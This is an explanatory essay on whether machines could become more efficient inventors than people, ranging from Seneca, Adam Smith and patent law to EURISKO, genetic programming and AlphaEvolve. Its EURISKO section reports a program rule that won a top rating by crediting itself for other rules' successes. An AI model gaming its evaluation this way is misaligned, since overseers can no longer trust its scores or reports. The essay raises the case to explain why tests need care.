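# Could machines become more efficient inventors than people, and can anyone forecast it?

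## What does it mean to say that machines could out-invent people?

Machine invention is the use of computers to find new and workable ways of doing or making things. Engineers have long used computers for parts of this work, especially calculation and simulation. The conjecture that machines could out-invent people means that they could eventually produce working inventions at lower cost, or in less time, than people can.

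One argument for the conjecture starts from the rank of inventors. Seneca, in a letter printed in *Seneca almost hits the mark on technological change* (2018), credited the clear windows and heated baths of his day to "the lowest grade of slaves", and computers now do much of the lowest-ranked work. Other people base the conjecture on what recent programs can do. Either way, the conjecture is ambiguous, because "inventing" can mean having ideas or delivering something that works. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about today's machines and still disagree about the conjecture.

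### Invention, discovery and adoption

A discovery is a new truth about the world or mathematics, while an invention is a new and workable way of doing or making something. The European Patent Office's *Guidelines for Examination* illustrate the difference with a railway sleeper. Finding that a known material withstands mechanical shock is a discovery, which nobody can patent. A sleeper made from that material puts the property to use, so it may qualify as an invention. Commercial adoption comes later, when a railway buys the sleepers and lays track on them.

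The line between discovery and invention is thin in places. A substance found in nature counts as a discovery until somebody shows that it has, say, an antibiotic effect, when it may become patentable. But the line matters for judging machines. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was used to build a database of more than 200 million predicted structures, according to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. If correct, those structures are facts about the world, but none of them is a drug.

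Economists who study new technology often use a looser definition. *Innovation* (Fagerberg, 2003) defines an invention as the first occurrence of an idea for a new product or process, and an innovation as the first commercialization of that idea, which can come several decades later. By this definition, Leonardo da Vinci has a fair claim to have invented the airplane, because he had advanced ideas for one, even though he lacked adequate materials, production skills and, above all, a power source. The definition is too loose for comparing people with machines, since a computer can generate ideas for new products indefinitely. Requiring the idea to be workable excludes Leonardo's airplane and most of the computer's ideas.

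### The steps of inventing

In the sleeper example, somebody first has to decide that cracked sleepers are a problem worth solving. The next step is to propose candidates, which are untested solutions such as a type of concrete, a composite or a different shape. A test is anything that shows whether a candidate works. It may be a loading rig for a sleeper, a program run for software, a proof checker for a mathematical method or a clinical trial for a medicine. Tests can therefore take anywhere from a fraction of a second to years.

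After the test, someone has to interpret the result, which can be difficult. If the sleeper cracks, the material may be wrong, the casting may have been bad, or the rig may have been out of adjustment. According to King, laboratories address this kind of doubt with a control sample that ought to pass, a reference material with known properties, and a repeat test on different equipment. Someone who misreads the result will discard a good candidate or keep a bad one.

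The last step is making the invention usable. Fagerberg points out that a firm that wants to sell an invention may need production skills and facilities, market knowledge, a way to distribute the product and enough money. The first versions of nearly all important innovations, from the steam engine to the airplane, were also crude and unreliable. When problems appear in the factory, the inventor therefore returns to the earlier steps of finding and testing new candidates.

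Computers used to help with one step of this process at a time, because a programmer had to write the software for each job. Language models loosened that restriction. A language model is a program that has been trained on large amounts of text and produces text, code or plans in reply to a request. An AI agent is a language model set to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as code, search or laboratory equipment. It can split the goal into subtasks, read papers, write and run software, check the results and change its plan. King stresses that a language model's fluency is only weakly connected to truth. The model can present an old idea as new, or propose a mechanism that makes no physical sense. Because candidate ideas become very easy to generate, the burden shifts to testing them.

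### Inventive efficiency

Inventive efficiency is the number of working new inventions per unit of cost or time, including the cost of testing and of failed candidates. Those costs can determine which inventor is more efficient. Suppose a program proposes ten thousand compounds overnight and a chemist proposes ten in a month. Each compound costs $1,000 to test. Two of the program's compounds work, and one of the chemist's does. The program proposed a thousand times as many compounds, but its testing cost per working compound was five hundred times as high.

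Counting ideas is therefore hopeless as a measure. Counting papers is not much better, because a paper need not contain an invention, and it has become worse now that programs can write them. *The AI Scientist*, a system from 2024, carried out a computational research project from idea through code to finished manuscript. King judges the insights from such systems to be largely incremental.

Patents look more promising, since an examiner has at least checked for novelty and some practical use. But a patent covers whatever its owner managed to claim. One product may rest on hundreds of patents, a firm may keep its best process secret, and many patented devices never reach a customer. A deeper problem for any count of inventions is deciding what counts as one invention. Fagerberg cites Kline and Rosenberg's 1986 warning against treating an innovation as a well-defined thing that enters the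 economy on a precise date. Later improvements may matter more than the first version, and the modern car could be counted as one invention or ten thousand. The best way around this problem is to give people and machines the same problem to solve and judge them by the same test.

Measures of efficiency also tend to leave out human labour. If a robot selects experiments quickly but a technician loads its plates, clears its jams and decides which readings to believe, the technician's hours should be counted too. King argues for measuring efficiency over the whole research cycle for this reason, and for comparing each system with people, simpler algorithms and random search. The comparison with random search is easy to forget. If a machine beats a person but not random search, the result shows little more than that the problem suits brute force.

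### Three claims of different strength

"Machines out-invent people" can mean at least three things.

- **The step claim:** a machine beats people at one step of inventing, such as proposing candidates.
- **The solo claim:** a machine working alone yields inventions more cheaply than a person working alone.
- **The team claim:** machines without people beat every team that includes people.

As worded, the conjecture is closest to the solo claim. But much of what people hope or fear from it depends on the team claim, because employers have a reason to keep paying inventors as long as some team of people and machines does better than machines alone. The step claim implies the least and is the easiest to establish; for arithmetic, a pocket calculator is enough.

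"Alone" also needs defining, because every machine has builders and someone usually gives it the problem. King proposes logging who chose the problem, supplied the key idea, designed the experiment, fixed the failures and interpreted the result. A machine should still count as working alone if a person replaced a reagent bottle, but not if a person provided the decisive idea.

Chess shows how far apart these claims can be. A chess program is not an inventor, but chess has clear winners and a long record. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, after losing to him 4–2 the year before. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributed its strength to sheer calculation, at some 200 million possible moves a second. No person can calculate nearly that fast, so the step claim held for looking ahead. The solo claim took somewhat longer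 to settle, because Kasparov drew two more matches against commercial programs in 2003. By 2010, he wrote, a $50 program for a home computer could crush most grandmasters.

Meanwhile, the claim that machines outperform teams of people and machines did not hold in chess. Kasparov describes a "freestyle" tournament that the site Playchess.com held in 2005, open to any combination of people and computers, which strong grandmasters entered with several machines each (reprinted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition*, 2010). *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that between 2005 and 2008 these mixed teams, which players called centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best machines, even though the programs were already stronger than any person.

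The human contribution was probably smaller than the story suggests. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later, stronger program to judge 850 freestyle performances from those years and about as many by computers playing alone. The freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places for matching the program's moves, but did slightly worse on average error per move. Yet even a narrow edge for mixed teams is enough to refute the team claim, which requires machines to beat every mixed team.

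The edge did not last. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person's job had often been to choose which program to trust when two of them disagreed. For years the programs were so strong that this no longer made sense. When rival programs with quite different designs made the choice worthwhile again, another program made it. By that account, which is a blog post rather than a measured comparison, the team claim held in chess by 2024.

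Shoresh found something similar in simulation when he paired Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. The pair had high potential to beat either program alone. A network trained to decide which program to follow made better choices than a chess expert did. So a human style of play was useful even when a program supplied it.

Outside chess, mixed teams often disappoint. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Losses were common in decision tasks, while gains were more likely in open-ended creative ones. Adding a person tended to worsen results when the AI alone already outperformed the person. But an average over many teams, some of them badly organised, is weak evidence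 about the best team, which is the one machines would have to beat. Studies also often fail to compare the team with the machine alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reviews recent chess research and cautions that an improvement in human play with a machine's help does not establish that the pair beats the machine. Establishing that requires measuring the person, the machine and the team.

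Chess also leaves out two steps of inventing. The rules supply the problem, and a winning move doesn't have to be turned into a usable product. People may keep an advantage in choosing problems and making things usable long after they have lost it in proposing candidate solutions. King counts choosing important questions and improvising in unfamiliar surroundings among present human strengths, but warns that these are tendencies, not permanent boundaries.

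### "Could" and "eventually"

In 2010, after computers had surpassed people at chess, Kasparov wrote that their superiority "had always been just a matter of time". In 1985, he had played thirty-two chess computers at once and beaten them all. His claim would have been just as hard to refute then, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict when computers would overtake people.

The word "eventually" makes the solo claim hard to refute. Without a date, the claim is true if machines out-invent people at any time. One clear success would confirm it, but no run of failures could refute it, because a believer can always answer that the machines need longer. The word "could" makes the claim even harder to refute, because if machines never overtake people only because nobody cares to pay for it, it may still be true that they could have. Only a proof of impossibility would count decisively against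 the conjecture in this form.

A claim that machines will never do something has the opposite problem, because one success would refute it but no amount of waiting could prove it. Kasparov, for example, also dismissed the prediction that computers would solve chess completely, which would mean knowing the result of perfect play. His reason was the number of possible games, about 10<sup>120</sup>. Both kinds of claim need reasons like this, about what the task requires and what machines can do, because neither sets a date by which it can be checked.

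The claim that machines can out-invent teams of people and machines is hard to prove. Even if machines beat every mixed team so far, someone may still propose a better one. At most, the claim can be shown to hold against the best teams anyone has assembled, which is roughly its status in chess.

The Nobel Turing Challenge aims to build, by 2050, AI systems that can automate discoveries of Nobel quality. King, who worked on the early robot scientist Adam and is hardly a neutral judge, considers progress ahead of schedule. He may be wrong, but because the goal has a date, people will be able to check after 2050 whether it was met, provided they have agreed beforehand on what counts as Nobel quality and how much human help is allowed. Success would still not settle the conjecture about invention, because the Challenge concerns discoveries, and a machine could make those without ever inventing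 a better product.

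## Have inventions come from the lowest-ranked workers?

The belief that inventing is work for people of low rank goes back at least to the Roman Stoic philosopher Seneca. Posidonius, a Greek Stoic of the first century BCE, had credited wise men with inventing the practical arts, from building houses to baking bread. Around 60 CE, Seneca replied that the credit belonged to the people who did the work, many of them slaves.

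According to Harland's *Barbarian wisdom*, Posidonius believed that sages had governed the first human societies and supplied them with inventions. He had no records of this, so he worked out how a clever observer might have proceeded. A sage who noticed that teeth crush grain and the stomach warms it could have ground grain between two stones, then wetted the flour and baked it. Posidonius added that the sages found such matters too petty for them and left them to "meaner assistants".

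Seneca rejected even that compromise in his Letter 90, translated as *On the Part Played by Philosophy in the Progress of Man*. He argued that the first makers of such things belonged to the same class as the people who still made them. As evidence, he credited the lowest slaves with devices that had appeared within living memory, including clear windows, heated baths and shorthand fast enough to keep up with a speaker. He added that farmers were still finding new ways to make the soil more fertile, and that the hammer and tongs must have come from someone with a mind "nimble and keen, but not great or exalted".

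Seneca claimed that people invent things for the work they are busy with, and that inventing is beneath a philosopher. He cared far more about the second claim. Harland takes his real target to be luxury, which Seneca associated with technical invention. Seneca's model of wisdom was Diogenes, who broke his cup as a needless possession after seeing a boy drink from his hand. If luxury was his target, Seneca had every reason to rank inventors as low as he could.

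Seneca also defended his view in a way that no example of a philosopher inventing something could refute. Posidonius had named a wise man, Anacharsis, as the inventor of the potter's wheel. Seneca doubted this, but added that even if Anacharsis had invented it, his wisdom was not the reason, just as a wise man who wins a race wins because he is fast.

Seneca's letter is therefore weak evidence about who invented what. It names no slave and describes no workshop. A later tradition credits Roman shorthand to Tiro, Cicero's secretary, who was his slave until Cicero freed him. If the tradition is right, Seneca was right that a slave devised it, but an educated secretary ranked far above the lowest grade of slave.

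### Adam Smith's workmen and slaves

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), the economist Adam Smith explained why workers might invent machines. He argued that when labour is divided, a worker who spends the day on one simple operation naturally looks for an easier way to do it. Smith thought that common workmen had originally invented many of the machines in such workshops. His example is a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy noticed that a string tied from the valve to another part of the engine would do the job for him, which left him free to play.

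In the same chapter, Smith credits some improvements to the makers of machines rather than the workmen who used them, and others to "philosophers", whose trade was to observe everything and who could therefore combine things that had little to do with each other. A worker may see how to improve a machine but have no way of knowing that a principle from a distant trade would make the machine unnecessary.

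He was much harsher about slaves, writing in Book IV, *Of Systems of Political Economy*, that they are "very seldom inventive" and that free people made all the most important improvements in machinery and the arrangement of work. He attributed this to how masters would react. If a slave proposed a way to save labour, the master would suspect him of laziness and of wanting to save effort at the master's expense, and the slave could expect abuse or punishment instead of a reward.

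Smith's evidence is second-hand. He took from Montesquieu a comparison between Hungarian mines, where free miners used a great deal of machinery, and neighbouring Turkish mines, where slaves worked with their arms alone. The Hungarian mines were no richer but cost less to work. Smith also inferred from the high price of fine cloth in antiquity that ancient machinery must have been clumsy, although he conceded that expensive dye explained much of the price of the woollens. Neighbouring mines can differ in many ways besides the status of the miners, and the price of cloth is weak evidence of who had ideas.

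In the mining example, if masters ignored their slaves' suggestions, that would explain why nobody in the Turkish mines invented the machines, but not why the owners failed to copy machines already working next door. Something else must have stopped them, perhaps the cost of the machines, the low cost of labour, or a lack of interest in how the work got done.

### Knowledge, reward and cheap labour

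Seneca and Smith agree that doing a job teaches a person things that an overseer doesn't know, such as which threads snap on a loom or which tunnels flood in a mine. This knowledge alone doesn't explain why slaves invented less than free workers doing the same job. Smith's explanation was that slaves gained nothing by improving the process. Their owners would have gained, but they knew the process only from a distance.

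If that argument depends only on who gains, it also seems to apply to any large organisation in which one person has the idea and another keeps the profit. An apprentice's suggestion costs the master money to try, and a wage worker's improvement usually enriches the employer. Smith would have to show that slavery left people with much less to gain from their ideas than ordinary employment did, which is plausible where masters punished suggestions and much less so where they rewarded them.

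Some ancient masters did reward their slaves. Rihll (2008), in *Slavery and technology in pre-industrial contexts*, examines seven factors in Greek and Roman slavery, including the skill the work needed, the workers' motivation and training, and the capital an innovation required. She concludes that slavery was compatible with technical progress when slaves worked for rewards, above all for their freedom. Slaves in manufacturing and services often did skilled or delicate work, for which threats are a poor incentive, and they had received training before or during their enslavement. Rihll adds that slavery forced people with different skills across borders of language and culture and concentrated them in large cities. She calls it the main agent of technology transfer and innovation in the ancient world.

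The reward had to be credible, because a master could legally go back on a promise of freedom. The historian Moses Finley observed that slavery would have been far less profitable if masters had done so as a rule. A London Review of Books essay on Finley's work objects that masters as a class lost if slaves stopped believing such promises, but a master with only a few slaves could break his word and leave other masters to bear most of the damage. Unless custom restrained him, his slaves had good reason to keep their ideas to themselves.

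The third explanation is that there was little demand for inventions, because plentiful slave labour made labour-saving devices unnecessary and unprofitable. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?* traces this view to Finley, Marc Bloch and Jean-Pierre Vernant. Suppose a mill costs 1,000 coins and saves 100 days of labour a year. If labour costs two coins a day, the mill pays for itself in five years. At half a coin a day it takes twenty, and a sensible owner may not buy it.

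The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion holds only if slave labour was cheap compared with machines, and the existence of slavery doesn't establish that. Owners had to buy and feed their slaves. An owner who could do the same work with five fewer slaves could sell those five, hire them out or give them other work, so saving their labour was worth money to him. The argument also fits poorly with the record of Greek engineering, which was impressive, and much of which came from cities such as Alexandria, where the extent of slavery is uncertain. Even if the argument succeeds, it explains why owners didn't buy machines but not who would have invented them.

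Finley may have put less weight on cheap labour than this account suggests. According to the London Review of Books essay, he attributed ancient stagnation to the outlook of the wealthy and denied that skill or capital was lacking. The essay also points out that he contradicts himself, asking what scope there was for technical growth before people had sources of power other than muscle, then mentioning in the next sentence that the water-mill existed and that few people used it. Cheap labour and the outlook of the wealthy can also work together as explanations. In *The End of the Past*, Koyama discusses the historian Aldo Schiavone's book of the same name and finds powerful its argument that the slave economy and aristocratic feelings of superiority reinforced each other. The result, in Koyama's summary of Schiavone, was a "peculiar equilibrium" in which the economy stagnated.

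Historians have since become less sure that there was any stagnation to explain. *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022) says that Finley's school, which held that status and slavery shaped the ancient economy more than profit did, has largely lost the argument since about 1990, though its opponents do not claim that Rome resembled the Europe of the 1600s and 1700s. *Innovation and Society in the Roman World* (2015) begins by criticising the earlier debate about technological progress as too narrow. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?* reports that Serafina Cuomo questions whether it makes sense to look for "progress" in antiquity at all, because craftsmen improved their methods in many separate places and hardly anyone wrote the improvements down.

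Her point also limits what anyone can claim about rank. Most of the people who wrote did not work with their hands, so low-ranked inventors are the most likely to be missing from the record. It is reasonable to believe that slaves and workmen invented a good deal. The better evidence concerns skilled slaves with some hope of freedom, and nobody can say what share of ancient inventions was theirs.

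### From human computers to machines

Low-ranked workers and computers are literally linked, because "computer" was once the name of a job. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony undertook to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables for the revolutionary government. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating machines, told the story in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). By his account, de Prony came across Smith's chapter on the division of labour and decided to manufacture logarithms the way Smith's workmen made pins.

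De Prony sorted his staff into three ranks. At the top, five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas. Below them, seven or eight people who knew mathematics well turned the formulas into starting numbers and checked the finished work. At the bottom, sixty to eighty people only added and subtracted.

Addition was enough because of a technique called the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are separated by gaps of 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. So the next gap is 9, and the next square is 16 plus 9, or 25. Someone who doesn't know what a square is can continue the table indefinitely. Logarithms need more layers of differences, and the results are close approximations that hold only over short stretches, but the daily work is still addition.

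Babbage reported that nine-tenths of the bottom rank knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. Work that required so little understanding was well suited to a machine. He designed his Difference Engine, named after the method, to do this work and expected it to replace the whole bottom rank, but he never completed it. Weber (2021) recounts in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* how electronic computers eventually put human computers out of work.

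De Prony's workshop fits badly with the idea that inventions come from the lowest-ranked workers. His adders did the arithmetic, but they did not know what the numbers were for, so they could hardly have improved the formulas. They saw only columns of figures, whereas Smith's boy could see the whole engine. Babbage, a wealthy mathematician who had never been one of the adders, designed the machine meant to replace them.

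### The argument from rank

The history suggests an argument that machines will become inventors. It can be set out in four steps:

1. People of the lowest rank have made many useful inventions.
2. They made them because they did the work and knew it closely.
3. Computers now do the lowest-ranked work.
4. Computers are therefore in the position from which inventions come, and since they are cheap to multiply, they may come to invent more efficiently than people.

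Low-ranked people probably made many inventions, but there were so many of them that this is little evidence of how efficiently they invented. Suppose nine in ten workers are low-ranked and together they make half of all inventions. Each high-ranked worker is then, on average, nine times as inventive as each low-ranked one. Showing that low rank favours invention would require comparing rates per person, which can't be done from the ancient record.

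Closeness to the work helps a person who can notice a problem and imagine an alternative. Looms controlled by punched cards were as close to weaving as any weaver, but they could do neither, and none ever improved itself. Even a machine that can propose improvements needs information about what goes wrong. A program that schedules deliveries may have every lorry's arrival time but no record of the broken gate that makes the drivers late, which a driver would know about after one morning.

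The claim that computers do the lowest-ranked work is only partly true. Computers took over routine calculation and record-keeping, much of which ranked low in an office. But cleaning and care work also rank low, and people still do most of both. Weber points out that earlier machines often replaced skilled or educated workers. The automated looms of the eighteenth century replaced the skills of master weavers, and the printing press displaced scribes. Electronic computers could then do large parts of mathematics and logic, which people had considered among the highest intellectual work, well before machines could do much seeing or grasping. Machines have tended to take over work that somebody could specify exactly, whatever its rank.

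The rank of work also changes once machines can do it. Weber quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's complaint that whenever researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people decide that it was "just a computation". If work loses prestige because machines can do it, we should expect to find machines doing low-prestige work, and we can't use that pattern to predict what they will do next. Inventing might lose prestige in the same way, but only after machines had learned to do it.

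The comparison of slaves with machines has an ugly history that goes back at least to Aristotle, and his version shows where the argument fails. In a passage that *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?* discusses at length, he called the slave a kind of living tool and wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. His imaginary shuttle obeys or anticipates orders. It replaces the slave's manual labor, but nothing in the passage suggests that it would invent a better loom.

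Slaves could invent things because they were people, with the same range of ability as their owners. War, birth or sale had put them at the bottom, so their rank was a poor guide to what they could do. Computers, by contrast, began with routine calculation because for decades they could do little else. Their low position reflected their abilities fairly well, so it isn't evidence of hidden talent.

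Incentives also differ, partly in machines' favour. A computer does not fear punishment or hope for freedom, so a bad master cannot frighten it into withholding a good idea. Slavery separated knowledge of the work from the profit of improving it, but a computer's owner can order it to look for improvements all day and keep the proceeds. However, Smith's boy found his problem because he was bored and wanted to play. A computer that opens a valve repeatedly does not get bored, so somebody has to tell it that the valve is worth thinking about.

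The argument's remaining strength is that a program can be copied in seconds, while a craftsman takes years to train. But this advantage has nothing to do with rank, and it matters only if the program can invent and if testing its proposals doesn't cancel the savings. The argument from rank therefore gives no reason to expect machines to become inventors. At most, it removes one bad reason for doubt, the feeling that inventing is too exalted for a machine. That feeling is no evidence of how hard inventing is to automate, and neither is Seneca's view that inventing was too lowly for a philosopher.

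### Who gets the credit in law

Governments have had to decide what happens when the apparent inventor is someone or something that cannot hold a patent. In the 1850s Ned, an enslaved man in Mississippi, devised a scraper for cultivating cotton, and Oscar Stuart, who claimed to own him, sought the patent for himself. American law required applicants to swear that they were the original inventor. Stuart could not truthfully swear this, and the Patent Office would not accept the oath from a slave. In 1858 the Attorney General, Jeremiah Black, agreed with the Commissioner of Patents that under existing law nobody could patent a machine invented by a slave. He added that a patent issued to the master would not protect the master in court.

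Ned's scraper is some evidence against Smith's low opinion of slaves as inventors. It also shows how the patent record came to understate them, since a historian who counted inventors from American patents of that period would find no slaves, however many had invented something.

Stephen Thaler raised a similar question about machines when he applied in several countries to patent a food container and named DABUS, an AI system he had developed, as the only inventor. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) reports that most jurisdictions, including the United States and China, rejected the applications because only a human being can be named as an inventor. Most courts did not consider whether a person and a program could be joint inventors, or whether Thaler could have received the patent by naming himself.

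In 2024 the US Patent Office issued guidance on inventions that people make with the help of AI. It used the Pannu factors, a test that courts apply to joint inventors, to judge whether a person had contributed enough. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025, saying that the test applies only between human beings. The new guidance treats AI as a tool and keeps the rule that only natural persons can be inventors. According to Shchetynin and colleagues, it relies on older cases that let inventors use "the services, ideas, and aid of others", and extends that principle to AI.

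In American law, an inventor is someone who contributes to the conception of the invention, which roughly means forming the idea of it. If a program supplied the whole idea and a person only asked for it, a patent naming that person is open to challenge. As in 1858, there would then be a new and useful device that nobody could validly patent.

The resemblance does not go much further. In 1858 officials accepted that Ned was the inventor but refused him a patent because the law had made him a slave. That was an injustice to a man who could have used the money and the recognition, and the remedy was to free him and give him the same rights as other people. The DABUS applications were refused under rules about who may be named as an inventor, and nobody has shown that DABUS lost anything as a result. Ned's owner, Stuart, could not get a patent either, while someone who uses AI as a tool can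 patent the result if the conception is their own.

In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that human and machine contributions are often too entangled to separate. They would name as inventor the person who directs the work and puts the invention into practice, even when AI supplies the decisive insight. If the law of 1858 had applied such a rule to slaves, a master who directed the work could have patented his slave's idea, which would have been theft from the slave. But the rule may be a sensible way to settle ownership when the contributor is a program, and Mukherjee and Chang say it does not imply that people and machines are moral equals.

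Patent registers may omit the contribution of machines, much as they once omitted Ned's, and a count of named inventors would not show how much machines invent. In most countries applicants need not explain how they arrived at an invention. The European Patent Office checks that the named inventor is human, but not that the name is correct. Unlike a human inventor, a program left out of an application cannot go to court, and an applicant who wants a secure patent has good reason to name a person.

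## How does a machine invent, and what has it produced?

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that holds for machines in general, anything a machine seems to invent comes from the person who programmed it.

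Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He doubted that people could meet Lovelace's standard, since an original idea may develop from something a teacher taught. He also reported that machines often surprised him. He argued that people who think machines cannot surprise us wrongly assume that anyone who grasps a fact sees all its consequences at once. Chess players, for example, have spent centuries working out what follows from rules that fit on a page.

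Turing admitted that many of his surprises came from his own hasty calculations, and surprise is a low standard because even a pair of dice can surprise us. But his point about consequences answers much of Lovelace's objection. A programmer can order a machine to search for something without knowing what it will find. The machine needs only a supply of candidates and a test. The rest of the objection concerns the people who chose the problem, supplied the test, and recognised that the result was worth having.

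### Searching with experts' rules

Early programs searched with rules that programmers had taken from experts. DENDRAL, developed at Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s, worked out the structure of unknown molecules. Its input was a chemical formula and a mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. The program listed the structures that the formula allowed and threw out those that chemists' rules excluded. It then predicted each remaining structure's spectrum and compared it with the measured one.

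The formula C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>6</sub>O, for example, allows two structures, ethanol and dimethyl ether. The most common fragment has a mass of 31 units for ethanol and 45 for the ether, so the spectrum identifies the substance. A larger formula may allow thousands of structures, which is why the chemists' rules mattered. King calls DENDRAL the first expert system, a program that combines written-down knowledge with search to reach an expert's level in a narrow field. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned new rules for reading spectra from examples, and a chemistry journal published some of them in 1976. Chemists had chosen the problem and judged whether the new rules made sense, while the spectrum provided the test.

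BACON, a program by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others, looked for laws in tables of numbers. Two of its rules were enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to orbit. BACON tried dividing one quantity by another if the two rose together, and multiplying them if one rose while the other fell. The numbers below are simplified.

| Distance (D) | Period (P) | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
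|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so BACON computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the ratio by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is the same in every row. BACON stops there because it is searching for a constant.

King values BACON less for the rediscovery itself than for showing that people can break part of discovery into explicit operations. But BACON left out a large part of discovery. Langley and his colleagues gave it two clean columns of numbers they knew to be related, whereas Kepler had to work out which quantities to compare and extract them from years of messy observations.

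Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the 1970s, started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts, such as sets, rather than a table of data to explain. It also had some 250 rules of thumb for making new concepts and rating how interesting they were. One rule was to look at extreme cases. AM applied it to the number of divisors a number has and arrived at numbers with exactly two, which are the primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew about both. The only test of a concept was AM's own rating of interest, and it was Lenat who looked through the output and recognised which concepts were important.

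Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also change its own rules of thumb. He used it in 1981 to design a fleet for a tournament of *Traveller*, a game of space combat in which players spend a fixed budget on ships. EURISKO simulated battles between designs and modified the winners, while Lenat reviewed the results and removed poor ideas. The fleet that won the tournament had a great many ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a new design. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the victory and the program about 40 per cent.

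The game's publisher had supplied the problem and, through the game's rules, the test. EURISKO did less well when it had to rate its own rules. One rule got a top rating without contributing anything, by adding its name to the list of contributors whenever another rule did something useful. Any machine that searches hard for a high score can go wrong in the same way, so the quality of the test matters as much as the quality of the search.

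### Evolving a design

Evolutionary search can work even where experts can't state the rules they use, provided someone can specify how to score the candidates. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, developed a form of it called genetic programming in the late 1980s and 1990s. The computer generates a population of random programs, scores each one, and copies the better ones with changes. Some changes are random, and others swap pieces between two programs. The computer then scores the new programs and repeats the process, often for many generations.

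Koza's team designed electrical circuits by evolving programs that contained instructions for building them, such as adding a capacitor or splitting a wire. A standard circuit simulator then calculated how each finished circuit would behave, and the score measured how far this was from the behaviour the team wanted. Nearly all the circuits in the first generation were useless, but some were slightly better than others, so the search could start from those.

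One run produced a filter with the same ladder-like layout that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917. By 2003 Koza and his colleagues had counted more than twenty cases in which the method matched a patented invention or produced something that might deserve its own patent. Matching an old patent is a reasonable standard, but Koza's team picked many of these targets knowing that a solution existed, which a real inventor wouldn't know.

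The new designs are better evidence. In 2005 the US Patent Office granted a patent on controllers produced by genetic programming, with Koza and two colleagues named as the inventors. A controller keeps something, such as an oven's temperature, at a chosen setting, and engineers had been refining the usual type for decades. People still chose the problem, defined good control, and had to notice that the evolved controllers were different enough from known ones to patent.

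NASA used evolutionary search to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in 2006. The mission's engineers specified the frequencies and directions in which the antenna had to work. Each candidate was a short set of instructions for bending and branching a wire, and an electromagnetic simulator scored the resulting shape. The winning design looked like an unfolded paper clip. When the planned orbit changed, the team changed the scoring criteria and evolved a new antenna in about a month.

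A simulator leaves things out, though, and an evolved design may depend on something the simulator gets wrong. So the engineers built the antennas and measured them before relying on them in orbit. Those measurements, rather than the score, showed that the antennas worked. The method is now old, and its main weakness is waste, because most random changes to a program or a circuit make it worse, and the computer has to run every one to find out.

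### Language models and automatic checkers

A language model can make better guesses about what to change. It has processed a great deal of code, so its edits are more likely to run and to resemble something a programmer might try. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced a system called AlphaEvolve in May 2025 that replaces random alteration with a language model and keeps the rest of the evolutionary method.

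Its best-known result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that brings this down to 49. AlphaEvolve looked for a scheme with fewer, and one cycle of its search went like this:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the output. Here the starting program was an ordinary numerical search for multiplication schemes, and it scored better if it found schemes with fewer multiplications.
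2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier program from its database, adds a few other successful ones with their scores, and puts them all into a request to a language model.
3. The model replies with edits, giving the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the edits and runs the new program. If the program crashes or does badly on a quick test, the trial ends there. Otherwise it goes through longer tests.
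5. The new program enters the database with its score, and later cycles may build on it.

After many cycles, the evolved program found a scheme with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers. A new way of multiplying matrices counts as an invention, if a small one, and anyone can check it by writing out the algebra. Schemes with as few as 46 multiplications had existed since about 1970, but they depend on swapping the order of the numbers being multiplied. They therefore cannot be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix, and Strassen's method is valuable because it can be.

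DeepMind's staff also tried AlphaEvolve on more than fifty open mathematical problems. They reported that it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions, where the previous record was 592. Other AI agents, which posted solutions publicly and borrowed from one another, had reached 604 by May 2026. A short program can check these arrangements by confirming that no two spheres overlap.

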